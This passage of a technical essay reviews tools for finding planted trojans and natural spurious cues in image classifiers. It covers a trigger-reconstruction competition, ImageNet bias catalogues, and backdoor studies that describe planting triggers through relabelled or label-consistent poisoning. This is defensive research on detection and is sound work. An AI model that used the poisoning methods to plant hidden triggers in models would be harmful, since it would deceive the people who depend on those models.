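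Yun and colleagues' entry, RFLA-Gen2, is a modified version of the generator-based tool that Casper's group introduced. It trains an image generator to make patches that produce the target label, and penalises patches that resemble the target class. It also compares the trojaned network with an ordinary one. When a network learns to label images with forks as "cicada", it may also confuse cicadas with classes that look like forks. For natural features, Yun and colleagues therefore checked whether the network's label for a generated patch was one of these newly confused classes. They trained the generator several times and selected the most effective patches.

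Moore and colleagues' entry, FEUD, first synthesises a rough patch, then uses CLIP to describe it in words, and finally uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to redraw the patch with the help of the description. The first step penalises patches that resemble the target class. Moore and Shriver's published code measures this resemblance with five pictures from Salient ImageNet, the dataset in which Singla and Feizi marked core and spurious features.

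In the captions that Moore and Shriver published with the code, the method named or came close to naming seven of the eight patch and natural feature triggers. The fork's caption describes a fork on a plate, and the sandwich's describes a hamburger. The apple's caption mentions only a blue and green object in someone's hands.

The captions for all four styles are wrong, and two describe something close to the target class. The elephant-skin style should make the classifier output "ice cream", and its caption describes a plate of food with a banana. The jaguar style should make it output "vizsla", a dog breed, and its caption describes a dog standing in grass. So the method can still describe the target class instead of the trigger, even when it penalises the target class, as Filan's objection would suggest. The last stage may make the mistake more convincing, because a diffusion model can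 draw a clear picture of whatever the caption describes.

Nicolson's entry, TextCAVs, produces words. It learns to convert CLIP's numerical representation of a word into a direction v in the activations of the network under test. If g is the gradient of the "cicada" score with respect to those activations, a small step of size ε in the direction v changes the score by about ε(g·v). A large g·v for "fork" therefore means that the network's "cicada" score is sensitive to forks. Nicolson got candidate words from a language model and ranked them by how much more sensitive the trojaned network was to each one than an ordinary network was. A user can also test a guess by typing in words, without needing pictures of the object.

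Tagade and Rumbelow's entry, Prototype Generation, constructs whole images and uses only a weak prior, to avoid images that look sensible but misrepresent what the network has learned. It adjusts the pixels directly, lightly penalising fine detail and applying small random shifts and distortions. Another term in the objective rewards differences between the images, so that some of them might show the trigger as well as the ordinary features of the class. Tagade and Rumbelow found that maximising the label's score tended to obscure the trigger, so they used a different objective, but they acknowledge that the problem remained to some degree.

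Five teams tried to guess the secret triggers. The fifth, Nguyen, used SNAFUE. The column headings give each trigger with its target label, and wrong guesses are in italics.

| Entry | Spoon (lawn mower) | Carrot (drum) | Chair (coho salmon) | Potted plant (punching bag) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |
| TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
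| FEUD | Spoon | *Basket* | Chair | Potted plant |
| Prototype Generation | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | *Christmas tree* |
| SNAFUE | Spoon | *Barrel* | *White dog* | *Boxing gloves* |

The teams made 15 correct guesses out of 20 without a list of options. This is more impressive than the survey results, although the teams were experts who could use any method. The weaker triggers were not harder to find. All five teams found the spoon and four found the chair, the two secret triggers with the lowest success rates, while only three teams found each of the other two. With four triggers and five teams, this could be chance, but it doesn't suggest that only strongly learned triggers are detectable.

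Some of the wrong guesses may reflect associations the network had learned. For example, boxing gloves often appear with punching bags, so the network may well associate the two. Finding a natural bias like this could be useful to a developer, but the competition counted such guesses as errors.

RFLA-Gen2 and TextCAVs found all four secret triggers, and both can compare the trojaned network with an ordinary one. The comparison helps find a trojan because only one of the networks has it. But two networks trained on ordinary ImageNet would probably both associate forks with food, so comparing them would tend to hide that association. To find a natural bias this way, a developer would need a second network known not to have it.

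Casper and colleagues conclude that existing methods can help people find all the patch and natural feature trojans, but that style trojans are still hard to find. They suggest that current tools may be bad at interpreting styles, or styles may be too hard for survey participants to recognise.

### Work since the competition

*TextCAVs* (2024) describes Nicolson's method and reports its third place in the competition and its four correct guesses. The paper's other experiments use an ordinary ResNet-50 and a collection of chest X-rays, neither with planted triggers. For the ResNet-50, the paper claims only that the method produces reasonable explanations.

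Other researchers have developed new ways to reconstruct triggers for computer security. *DISTIL Data Free Inversion of Suspicious Trojan Inputs via Latent Diffusion* (Mirzaei, 2025) uses the gradients of a suspect network to steer a diffusion model towards its trigger. The results help identify trojaned networks and their target labels. This continues a trend Casper described to Filan, in which adversarial patches became easier to interpret as researchers moved from adjusting pixels to using image generators and then diffusion models.

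*Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) describes a similar contest using models that forecast several measurements over time. Between May and August 2025, contestants tried to reconstruct the triggers hidden in 45 of these models without knowing the triggers' shapes or how long each one took to have an effect. They submitted their reconstructions as data files, so there was no need to ask people what an image resembled.

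## The case for studying biases that datasets already contain

The cicada network associates forks with cicadas because experimenters made it do so. Developers need tools that find unintended faults, and the networks people use already contain such faults. On this view, researchers should test the tools on those faults directly. A tool may pass a test with a planted trigger only because the experimenters' choices happened to suit it. A natural bias has realistic strength and surroundings, and finding one also gives developers something to fix.

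Experimenters who plant a bias know what it is, but people can also confirm a natural bias, for instance by showing a classifier bird feeders without hummingbirds. Moayeri, Singla and Feizi (2022) warn in *Hard ImageNet* that results from datasets with injected cues may have "limited transferability to more general domains". Researchers who searched ImageNet for existing cues have found them in hundreds of its classes.

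### Judging the neurons behind each class

To build Salient ImageNet, Singla and Feizi first found the five neurons that contribute most to each class's score. For each of the 2,048 neurons in the layer just before the scores, they averaged the neuron's value over the training photographs that the network assigned to the class, then multiplied that average by the neuron's weight for the class. A neuron with an average of 1.5 and a weight of 0.4, for example, contributes 0.6 to the score.

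They used an adversarially trained network, which is trained on pictures that a program has slightly altered to mislead it. Neurons in such networks tend to respond to things that people can recognise. For each neuron, crowd workers saw the five photographs that activated it most, heatmaps of the regions responsible, and copies of the photographs that a program had altered to activate the neuron even more. The copies helped when a heatmap was ambiguous. For example, one heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered copy showed that the neuron responded to the wires.

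Singla and Feizi examined five neurons for each of 232 classes, 1,160 in total. Workers judged 160 of them (13.8%) to be spurious, across 93 classes. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt", they judged all five neurons spurious. Food was a confusing cue for "plate" and "ice cream". The "plate" result resembles Casper's example of forks and food, except that here the food may suggest the tableware.

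Slice discovery works from a model's errors, so it can miss a cue that leads the model to the right answer. Singla and Feizi chose their neurons without using errors. Their best example is the class "drake", a male duck, where an ordinary ResNet-50 was 95.4% accurate on their photographs. Adding mild noise to any spurious region, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while noise on any core region, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points. They preferred noise to black patches because a network that has never seen black patches may fail on them for reasons unrelated to the cue.

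In *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022), Wang, Moayeri and colleagues extended the search to all 1,000 classes. Their annotators judged 630 of 5,000 neurons (12.6%) to be spurious, across 357 classes. Wang and colleagues also tried the method on CelebA, where researchers had mostly studied the link between blond hair and being female. Some of the neurons used to predict hair colour responded to faces, and the portraits that activated them most and least differed in skin colour. A classifier may therefore associate brown skin with brown hair. Supporters of natural biases hope for discoveries like this, since nobody had designated skin colour as the cue to find. But the evidence comes from looking at portraits, and an error rate for blond people with brown skin would be more convincing.

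### Comparing photographs with and without the cue

Wang and colleagues also ranked the photographs in each class by how strongly the spurious cues appeared. For each spurious neuron, they calculated how many standard deviations a photograph's value was above or below the class average, averaging the results if a class had several such neurons. An otter in water ranks higher than an otter on land. They then tested 89 networks on the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked of each class's 50 validation photographs. The networks were 10 to 30 percentage points less accurate on the lowest-ranked photographs, which lacked the cues.

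Ten photographs are too few to measure the bias in a single class. If a network is right 75% of the time on both groups, the difference in accuracy between them has a standard error of about 19 points. Averaging over 357 classes reduces this to about 1 point, so chance does not explain the overall gap. Other differences between the photographs might, since an otter on land may also be in an unusual pose. *Corner Cases* (2025) points to an effect in the other direction, reporting that spurious cues in ImageNet tend to be stronger when the object is smaller. If so, the photographs with the strongest cues are harder to classify because their objects are smaller, and the gap understates how much networks rely on the cues.

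In 15.7% of the classes, the networks did worse when the cues were present. For "car wheel", they were 54.2 points less accurate on the photographs with the strongest cues, which show the body of the car. ImageNet has separate classes for cars, so predicting one of them counts as an error. In the five classes where the effect was largest, 80% of the high-ranked photographs contained objects from several classes, compared with 8% of the low-ranked ones. A test on natural data therefore has to separate the network's biases from mistakes in the labels.

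The gaps for individual classes were similar across networks, with an average correlation of 0.69. Wang and colleagues conclude that biases depend more on the data than on how developers train a network. If they are right, a catalogue made with one network is useful for many others. However, every network classified the same 20 photographs in each class, so a few unusually hard photographs could also have made the gaps similar.

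### Separating the feeder from the bird

Neuhaus and colleagues looked for combinations of neurons, because a class's most important neurons often respond to the same thing. In the network that Singla and Feizi used, the top five neurons for "hummingbird" picked out similar photographs, and none picked out the bird feeder.

Their method starts from the products of each neuron's value and weight, which add up to a class's score. Principal component analysis then finds groups of products that rise and fall together across the class's training photographs. Suppose two neurons respond to parts of a feeder, and in one photograph each product is 2 above its class average. The component for these two products is (1/√2, 1/√2). Multiplying the photograph's deviation along this component, 4/√2, by the sum of the component's entries, 2/√2, gives 4. The feeder component therefore adds 4 to the hummingbird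 score, which multiplies the odds of that label by e⁴, or about 55.

For each class, Neuhaus and colleagues took the 128 components that varied most. For each component, they used a program to alter a plain grey image, within a fixed limit, to maximize the component's contribution. They kept the ten components whose images the network assigned to the class most confidently. One of the images for "hummingbird" showed a feeder and no bird.

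A researcher then inspected the ten images for every class, along with training photographs and heatmaps. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in all. The researcher marked 337 of the 10,000 components as spurious, and a second person agreed on 322 of them, in 233 classes. Those 322 are 3.2% of the components, a much lower share than the 12.6% that Wang and colleagues found, partly because Neuhaus and colleagues counted only features that met their definition of harmful.

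To confirm the suspected cues, the researchers sorted the nine million pictures in OpenImages, a public collection, by each component's contribution. From the top-ranked pictures, they selected those that showed the cue but not the object. Four classifiers all labelled some photographs of graffiti "freight car" and some photographs of plants "koala". Two of the feeder photographs showed bees on the feeder, and the classifiers still labelled them "hummingbird", although ImageNet has a class for bees.

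An ordinary test set would miss these errors, but it can reveal errors when two classes share a cue. For example, jets of water appear with both fireboats and fountains but are more common with fireboats, so classifiers label many fountains as fireboats.

Neuhaus and colleagues built a dataset called Spurious ImageNet from 100 of the cues, with 75 photographs of each cue without its object. They scored networks on each class by AUC. For hummingbirds, this is the probability that a network gives a higher hummingbird score to a random photograph of a hummingbird than to a random photograph from the feeder set. A network that recognised the bird should easily reach 1. An ordinary ResNet-50 averaged 0.851 over the 100 classes, and ConvNeXt-L, a more accurate network, averaged 0.803. ConvNeXt-L averaged 0.910 after pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet, which has separate classes for some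 of the cues, including bird feeders.

AUC can make a network look better than it is, because it measures only which photographs get the higher scores. One network had an AUC of 0.93 for "quill" but gave that label to more than 70% of the photographs that showed handwriting and no quill. For "puck", the AUC was 0.69, and the network gave the label to every photograph without a puck. Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that the network had never learned what a puck is. In the training photographs, the puck is tiny or out of sight, and the hockey players and the edge of the rink fill the picture.

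### Classes that networks recognise without the object

Hockey pucks are also in Hard ImageNet, a dataset that Moayeri and colleagues built from the 15 classes for which annotators had judged all five neurons to be spurious. The other classes include snorkels, skis and sunglasses. Crowd workers outlined the objects in the photographs so that the researchers could remove them. The table gives the accuracy of two networks, a ResNet-50 and a transformer called DeiT, after their last layers had been retrained to distinguish only these 15 classes.

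| Validation photographs | ResNet-50 | DeiT |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.3% | 96.8% |
| Object painted grey | 75.9% | 84.2% |
| Box around the object painted grey | 69.4% | 80.5% |
| Box filled with nearby background | 67.4% | 81.2% |

Guessing would give 6.7% accuracy. The networks still identified most of the missing objects when a whole box was painted over, which hides the outline that remains if only the object is painted grey. Accuracy fell much further when the researchers removed objects from RIVAL10, a set of more typical ImageNet classes with outlined objects from *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, 2022).

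Objects in Hard ImageNet are smaller than those in RIVAL10 and further from the centre. Standard preparation of test images crops the edges, which sometimes removes the object completely. A network can then give the expected label only by using the context. These 15 classes are extreme cases, chosen for their strong cues, so the figures are weak evidence of how far networks rely on context in ImageNet's other 985 classes.

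### What the catalogues leave out

A catalogue of natural biases contains only what its method could detect. Singla and Feizi found more spurious neurons at ranks four and five than at higher ranks, which suggests that they would have found others by looking beyond the top five. Neuhaus and colleagues report that the earlier catalogue had no spurious feature for 46 of Spurious ImageNet's 100 classes, including hummingbirds, koalas and freight cars.

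The overlap between the two catalogues allows a rough estimate of how many classes have a spurious feature. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. The earlier catalogue listed 54 of the 100 classes in the later one, so it may have found about 54% of all classes with a spurious feature. Since it listed 357 classes, the total would be about 660 (357/0.54). Both searches used the last layers of adversarially trained networks and probably missed some of the same cues, which would make the true number higher. It would be lower if annotators marked some features as spurious by mistake.

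*SpurLens* (2025) takes its suspected cues from a language model instead of from neurons. GPT-4 suggested 32 possible cues for each of the 100 classes in Spurious ImageNet. The study then tested five models that handle both pictures and text, comparing how well they recognised the object in 50 pictures with a cue and 50 without it. For "tench", a freshwater fish, the largest difference ranged from 5.3 to 22.0 points across the models. The cue that produced it was a net for one model, a dock for another, a fishing rod for a third and reeds for the other two.

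This method can find cues that no single neuron represents, but a language model would probably not suggest a copyright tag as a cue for horses. Picking the largest of 32 differences also makes chance variation look like bias. If a model recognises the object 90% of the time, each difference has a standard error of about 6 points, so the largest could easily be 10 points without any bias.

People also have to decide which features are spurious, and they disagree. For the class "groom", four of the five neurons that Singla and Feizi examined responded to nearly identical pictures. By majority vote, workers labeled three of them spurious and one core, and three of the four votes were 3 to 2. We should expect such results for a doubtful feature. If each worker has a 60% chance of answering "spurious", a majority of five will choose that label 68% of the time, and four identical neurons will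 all get the same label less than a quarter of the time. Neuhaus and colleagues avoided close votes by requiring two people to agree. But the second person checked only what the first had marked, so this removed doubtful features without recovering any the first had missed.

### Whether a lone feeder shows the cause

If a classifier labels a picture "hummingbird" when it shows no hummingbird, something else in the picture must have caused the answer. The cause may be the garden where the feeder hangs rather than the feeder itself. The feeder component also responded to red flowers, and many of the OpenImages pictures selected with it showed flowers and no feeder, so Neuhaus and colleagues had to collect more pictures of feeders from Flickr. Similarly, if a photograph of a fork without food also shows a plate and a tablecloth, either of those could have caused the classifier's answer.

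The photographs in Spurious ImageNet also can't show how often the errors happen, because a picture was included only if at least two of four classifiers had already mislabelled it. Neuhaus and colleagues therefore collected ten more photographs for each of three cues without using a network to choose them. Their adversarially trained ResNet-50 labelled 6 of the 10 feeders "hummingbird", 8 of the 10 pictures of buildings or canals "gondola", and 7 of the 10 American flags "flagpole". These rates are high but imprecise, since six out of ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 26% to 88%. This network is also much less accurate on ImageNet than an ordinary ResNet-50 (57.4% compared with 81.2%).

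They then altered the network so that the spurious components could no longer raise a class's score. On the same 30 photographs, the errors fell to 3, 4 and 0, while accuracy on ImageNet fell by only 0.6 points. This is stronger evidence than the photographs alone that the components caused errors, because only their contributions changed. The seven remaining errors must have come from other parts of the network's calculation.

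In another experiment, an image generator added the cue to existing pictures. Adding graffiti, for example, changed the classifier's answer to "freight car". But the procedure also adjusted the picture to raise the classifier's confidence in that label, so the procedure itself favored a change of answer.

### Cues that come together

A benchmark of real photographs may measure a different cue from the one it is meant to measure. Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, studied four sets of photographs that researchers use to measure gender bias in models that handle pictures and text. They trained a small network to predict whether a photograph showed a man or a woman from only a list of the objects in it. It was right 71% to 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Another network, given the photographs with the person blacked out, was right 58% to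 66% of the time.

To measure bias, the researchers asked each model questions such as whether the person in the picture was selfish, then subtracted the share of "yes" answers for women from the share for men. They measured again after altering the photographs without changing the person's apparent gender. For LLaVA-OneVision, covering 10% of the objects changed the result by 20% on average, and slightly blurring the background changed it by 166% on one set of photographs. Brightness had little connection with gender in most sets, and changing it had little effect. Covering objects also moved another model, Qwen2-VL, from least biased to second most biased on one set.

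The large percentages can be misleading, because they are relative to the original difference. If the share of "yes" answers is 0.6 points higher for men, and after blurring it is 0.4 points higher for women, the difference has moved by only 1 point, but that counts as a 167% change. Hirota and colleagues excluded only differences below 0.5 points. Black boxes and blurring may also affect a model's output in ways unrelated to gender. For question-answering models, the correlation between how well a feature predicted gender and how much altering it changed the result was only 0.31.

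Their main point holds despite these doubts. A model may be responding to the objects around women rather than to women themselves, and the usual score is no help in distinguishing the two. They don't think anyone can build a benchmark free of such cues, so they recommend publishing each bias score with how much it changes when the other features change. A developer testing for a link between forks and pasta could likewise cover the fork, then the plate, and report both effects.

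### Creating a known bias by selection

Experimenters can also create a known bias by choosing which real pictures to train on, without changing any labels. Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) did this in *SpurBreast*, training networks to detect whether a slice of an MRI scan contained a tumour, using scans from more than 900 breast cancer patients. The records listed more than 100 features of the patients, their treatment and the scanners, so the researchers could take every training slice with a tumour from patients with one feature and every slice without a tumour from patients with another. In one version, all the slices with tumours came from scanners with a magnetic field of 1.5 tesla and all the tumour-free slices came from 3-tesla scanners.

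The validation pictures had the same bias as the training pictures. The test pictures came from 150 patients chosen at random. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50.

| Cue tied to the label | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| None (600 training patients) | 76% | 82% |
| Type of surgery | 70% | 74% |
| Menopause status | 85% | 71% |
| Ethnicity | 85% | 72% |
| Magnetic field strength | 99% | 52% |
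| Vertical orientation | 100% | 52% |

In every biased set the cue matched the label perfectly, yet its effect ranged from slight to overwhelming. Differences in predictivity can't explain this. The likely reason is what Hermann and colleagues call availability, because a network can detect the scanner's field strength in a picture much more easily than the type of surgery, even though people cannot see the difference between the two scanners' pictures. The sets also differed in size, but an unbiased set with only 150 training patients still gave 77% on the test, so a shortage of data is unlikely to fully explain the results for the two cues that gave 71% and 72%. Won and colleagues repeated the experiment ten times with different patients for the two strongest cues and got about the same result each time.

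Orientation does not really belong with the others, because the researchers created it by turning pictures upside down. Field strength is the only strong cue they made purely by selection.

Won and colleagues built the dataset to study how networks learn such cues and did not use it to compare debugging tools, but the method would suit that purpose too. To tie forks to pasta, experimenters could keep only the photographs of pasta that contain a fork and only the photographs of other foods that don't. Every label would be correct, unlike the labels for the cicada network, and the experimenters would still know which association to look for. However, they would first need to know which photographs contain forks, and they would have to discard the photographs that don't fit. In the MRI study, selecting by ethnicity left only 200 patients for training.

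## Whether planted associations resemble natural ones

If a network treated planted associations exactly as it treats natural ones, researchers could test their tools on either. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that the two do not differ in kind. Even if they are right, a planted association may be stronger than a natural one, contradict the object in the picture, or be the only misleading cue for its label. Any of these differences could make the planted association easier or harder to find.

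### Triggers as ordinary features

Khaddaj and colleagues generated pictures of hats and pasted them onto ImageNet photographs of cats, without changing any labels. A network trained on these pictures was more likely to answer "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture of something else. A cat in a hat is unusual, but the label is correct, so a program looking for tampering has little evidence to find. Some triggers arise without tampering. Khaddaj and colleagues cite earlier work on CIFAR-10 in which adding antlers to pictures of other things made networks more likely to answer "deer".

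Statisticians can identify corrupted measurements when they know roughly how the good ones are distributed. Nobody has a comparable description of photographs, so every method for detecting triggers must assume something about the trigger or the data. Some methods assume that the trigger is small, which is not true of the hat. Others assume that the altered pictures form a separate cluster in the network's activations, but an attacker who knows this can avoid creating one.

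A similar limit applies to finding natural biases. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) cites a proof that two causal models can produce the same training data but differ in which feature will remain reliable. A program that has only photographs of pasta with forks, all labelled "pasta", cannot determine whether the label refers to the pasta or the forks.

These arguments are about what a program can detect from the data alone. A person who sees a plate of pasta labelled "cicada" knows that the label is wrong. The arguments also do not establish whether networks learn the two associations equally well, which depends on how strong each association is.

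### Measuring a feature's strength

Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They define a feature as a yes-or-no property of a picture, such as containing a fork, and its strength as the effect of adding one more training picture that has it. Let g(k) be the average margin on new pictures with the feature when exactly k training pictures have it. The margin is the score of the picture's assigned label minus the highest score of any other label. The strength at k is then

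s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Suppose networks trained with 100 pictures of forks labelled "cicada" give new fork pictures an average margin of −2.00 for "cicada", and networks trained with 101 give −1.98. The fork's strength at 100 pictures is the difference, 0.02. The assumption is that the trigger is stronger than any other feature that occurs in the same number of pictures.

To estimate strength, they planted small patterns in CIFAR-10 in eight different ways. For each one they trained 100,000 small networks on random halves of the pictures, which took about a day on 16 graphics processors. They then fitted a linear formula that estimates the margin on each picture z by adding up a weight w(z, i) for every picture i in the half used for training. If w(z, i) is large, training on picture i helps the network give z its assigned label.

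A network that learns the trigger from some pictures can use it to classify others that contain it, so the method looks for a group of pictures with large weights between them. Because finding the best group exactly is impractical, the program starts with a random group and swaps pictures in and out for as long as this increases the total weight within the group. Khaddaj and colleagues ran this search 1,000 times for each of ten group sizes. They then removed the 10% of pictures that scored highest for appearing in these groups (20% in one experiment) and trained a new network on the rest.

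Before the removal, the networks correctly classified 11% to 76% of test pictures with the trigger, depending on the experiment. Afterwards, they got 83% to 85% right. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

In one experiment the assumption failed at first. The trigger was in 5% of the training pictures and produced the target label 96.4% of the time, but its measured strength was close to zero. The models were trained on random halves of the data, and each half already contained so many examples of the trigger that one more made almost no difference. When Khaddaj and colleagues trained on random samples of 30% instead, the measured strength rose and the method worked. A trigger's strength in this sense therefore differs from its success rate. The smiley patch could have a high success rate and almost no strength, while the fork, which works less than a third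 of the time, might still become more effective with every extra picture.

### Triggers made from real objects

The patterns in these experiments were a few pixels across. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues instead looked for triggers among objects that people had photographed together. They drew a graph in which each point is an object and each line between two points shows how many photographs include both. An object with many strong links, such as jeans in OpenImages, is a candidate trigger. The method then picks classes that often appear with jeans but seldom with each other, such as guitars, motorcycles and umbrellas, and mislabels the photographs that include jeans.

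One candidate trigger in ImageNet was the chainlink fence, which appears with tigers, cougars and red wolves. An ordinary classifier may already use a fence as a cue for zoo animals. If so, the same object could be a natural cue for one label and a planted trigger for another.

Wenger and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on small datasets from OpenImages, usually with ten classes, and relabelled photographs making up 20% of the training data. The networks gave the target label to 68% of the pictures with the trigger. They were right on 72% of the other pictures, compared with 79% for networks trained without a trigger. The share of altered photographs was 300 times the share for the fork, yet the triggers were still less reliable than the smiley. Real objects seem harder to turn into reliable triggers than pasted pictures, though the datasets differ too much for a precise comparison.

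They also tried four methods for detecting backdoors. One identified the right target label in only 16% of the networks. Two others found 10% and 4% of the relabelled photographs. The fourth found 65%, but removing those photographs and training again lowered the trigger's success by only 4% on average. Some of these methods look for unusual pictures, so the large share of altered photographs may have contributed to the failures. The results still give reason to doubt that a tool that works on pasted patches would also work on real objects, even when experimenters have planted both.

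### Triggers that nobody planted

Networks trained on clean data also respond to triggers. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, examined 56 such networks, 40 of them image classifiers. They searched for triggers with a method that resembles feature synthesis, with a penalty on alterations that are too large. They counted a trigger only if it was no larger than the corresponding triggers planted in earlier studies.

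They found 315 triggers, with at least one in every network. For one ImageNet classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture produced the target label on 93.8% of the 50,000 validation photographs. The planted smiley works about as often but is much larger. So a planted patch may not be the most effective one for its label, and a tool that searches for effective patches could find one that nobody planted.

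Most of these triggers are probably not much like a fork. Tao and colleagues suspect that the networks have learned low-level features of the dataset, which would make the triggers more like compression traces than objects a person could name. If a trigger's pattern occurs in no training picture, its strength is undefined under Khaddaj and colleagues' definition. Some of the triggers are also hardly evidence of a fault. One kind, which replaces half of the picture with half of a picture from another class, worked almost every time on the CIFAR-10 classifiers, but "aeroplane" is a reasonable answer for a picture that is half aeroplane.

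To look for the cause, Tao and colleagues built triggers that worked on three CIFAR-10 networks and tried them on five others with different designs. Most worked more than 70% of the time, and the least successful kind still changed about half of the answers on some networks. They concluded that the dataset is the main cause, since all the networks were trained on it. The design and the training procedure, which the researchers also varied, mattered less. Training the same designs on a different set of pictures of the same ten classes would test the conclusion more directly, by showing whether the triggers stopped working.

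Three existing programs for finding planted triggers found 24, 53 and 65 natural ones. They found fewer than Tao and colleagues partly because they look for small patches, while Tao and colleagues also counted other alterations, such as changes of style. The results for STRIP, one of four methods that Wenger and colleagues tried, show more clearly how natural triggers differ from planted ones. STRIP lays other pictures over a suspicious one and checks whether the network's answer changes. A planted trigger usually still controls the answer, but natural triggers blended in with the overlaid pictures. For patches meant to work on any photograph, STRIP missed at least 20% of the altered pictures in 17 of 20 ImageNet classifiers.

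Tao and colleagues attribute this to the source of the features. A planted trigger, such as a coloured patch, is not part of the original photographs, while natural triggers exploit features that the network uses for normal classification. The fork is closer to the natural triggers in this respect, because ImageNet already contained forks before anyone changed a label.

### How strong the fork is

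Casper and colleagues warn that trojans may be easier to find than real bugs, citing work by Khaddaj and colleagues that gives this warning only limited support. Khaddaj and colleagues tested small, fixed patterns in CIFAR-10 and compared them with features that appeared in the same number of pictures. They did not test a fork as a trigger in ImageNet or compare it with a natural bias learned from many more photographs.

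The warning probably applies mainly to patches and styles, since the trojans triggered by natural features worked less than half the time. Some natural biases seem stronger than that. For example, Neuhaus and colleagues' network labelled lone bird feeders "hummingbird" six times out of ten.

But these figures come from different tests. Suppose a fork adds 5 to the score for "cicada", a plate of pasta adds 7 to the score for "pasta", and every other score is zero. The network outputs "pasta" when both are in the picture and "cicada" when only the fork is. The same association would therefore have a success rate of 0% on pictures of a fork beside a plate of pasta and 100% on pictures of a fork on a bare table.

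Casper and colleagues measured the fork's success on validation photographs, where it usually competed with the photograph's main subject. The feeders were shown alone, so they had less competition. A fork that determines the label 30.8% of the time alongside other objects could therefore be a stronger cue than a feeder that does so 60% of the time without them. A fair comparison would require running the cicada network on photographs of forks alone, or testing the feeder in photographs of other ImageNet objects.

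### Cues that agree with the object

A fork in a correctly labelled photo of pasta is redundant, because the classifier could identify the pasta from the food alone. If the same photo is labelled "cicada", the classifier has to give the fork more weight than the food to predict that label.

The logistic penalty shows how much relabelling changes the training. Suppose a network already recognises the food and scores "pasta" 4 points above "cicada". Each photograph changes the weights in proportion to 1/(1 + e^m), where m is the score of the photograph's label minus the score of the other label. This factor is 0.018 for a photograph correctly labelled "pasta" (m = 4) and 0.982 for one relabelled "cicada" (m = −4), about 55 times as large. The network classifies the correctly labelled photograph as "pasta" even if the fork has no weight. It also classifies the relabelled one as "pasta", contrary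 to its new label, until the fork or something else in the picture adds more than 4 points to "cicada".

A natural fork association can still be as strong as a planted one, because 55 ordinary photographs together affect training as much as one relabelled photograph. The difference is also smaller early in training. Before a network has learned anything, m is zero for both photographs and their effects are equal. A network trained from scratch can therefore put weight on the fork before the food has made it redundant. The trojaned network had already learned to recognise food when it learned "cicada" from forks, so the relabelled photographs had their greatest advantage.

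Security researchers have dealt with redundancy when designing attacks. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) sought to plant triggers without using wrong labels, because wrong labels might make an inspector suspicious. They altered pictures to make them hard to classify, though the pictures still looked right to a person, and added the trigger so that the network would rely on it as the easier thing to learn. This suggests that a network learns less from a trigger when it appears next to an easily recognised object.

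Khaddaj and colleagues tested relabelled and correctly labelled pictures, each with and without this extra step. The table gives the share of test pictures with the trigger that received the target label, without a defence and after each of two methods for removing altered pictures. One method, inverse self-paced learning, assumes that altered pictures do not help the network classify ordinary ones.

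| Training pictures with the trigger | Share of training data | No defence | Inverse self-paced learning | Khaddaj and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label, corner pattern or three-part pattern | 5% | 96.4% and 99.2% | 0.7% and 0.8% | 1.4% and 2.3% |
| Correct label, object made hard to classify | 5% | 58.6% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Correct label, object left as it was | 5% | 26.1% | 9.9% | 3.6% |
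| Correct label, object left as it was | 10% | 50.6% | 26.1% | 3.4% |

When 5% of the training pictures contained the trigger, it worked almost every time if their labels were wrong and about a quarter of the time if their labels were correct. The comparison was not controlled, because Khaddaj and colleagues also randomly altered the training pictures, but only in the experiments with wrong labels. Still, the difference is large and in the direction the redundancy argument implies.

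Inverse self-paced learning almost eliminated the trigger's effect when the labels were wrong, but left much of it in place when the labels were right and the objects were easy to recognise. Testing it only on relabelled pictures would have overstated its effectiveness. The method based on feature strength worked in both cases, so a redundant trigger can still be detectable.

Redundancy can also hide a cue from a debugging tool. Suppose a fork adds 6 points to the score for "pasta" in an ordinary network and 6 points to the score for "cicada" in a trojaned one, and the food adds 4 points to "pasta" in both. Considering only these two labels, the ordinary network gives "pasta" a probability of 99.995%, which falls to 98.2% when an occlusion tool covers the fork. The trojaned network gives "cicada" a probability of 88%, which falls to 2% when the fork is covered. A user who watched the probabilities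 would notice only the planted cue, but a tool that measured the scores would report a drop of 6 points in both networks.

Slice discovery has a similar advantage with relabelled triggers, because it works from errors. If a fork makes the classifier label a picture of pasta "cicada", there is an error to find, but when a fork helps it choose "pasta", the answer is usually correct.

Redundancy could help or hinder feature synthesis. Ordinary photographs often show forks with pasta, so an image generator trained on them may readily add a fork when asked for "pasta". But a person viewing the result has no obvious reason to single out the fork, since it belongs in the scene, whereas anything that isn't an insect stands out in an image generated for "cicada".

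Natural and planted biases both vary in how redundant they are. When a hockey puck is out of sight, for example, the rink may be the only useful evidence. Among planted cues, the hats on cats agree with their labels, as do the printed numbers that Denain and Steinhardt added to photographs and the MRI scans that Won and colleagues selected by scanner. The conflict in the fork trojan therefore comes from relabelling, and experimenters can avoid it by planting the cue another way. Agreement with the label may be one reason saliency methods did so much worse with the printed numbers than with backdoor triggers.

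### Several cues for one label

A photograph of pasta may contain a fork, a plate and a tablecloth, all of which suggest food. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), Li and colleagues studied networks that can use more than one such shortcut. They built UrbanCars, a dataset in which both the background and a second object predict the type of car. They also made ImageNet-W, which adds a watermark to ImageNet's pictures, because they had found that classifiers associate this kind of watermark with cardboard cartons. Training methods that made a network depend less on one shortcut often made it depend more on another.

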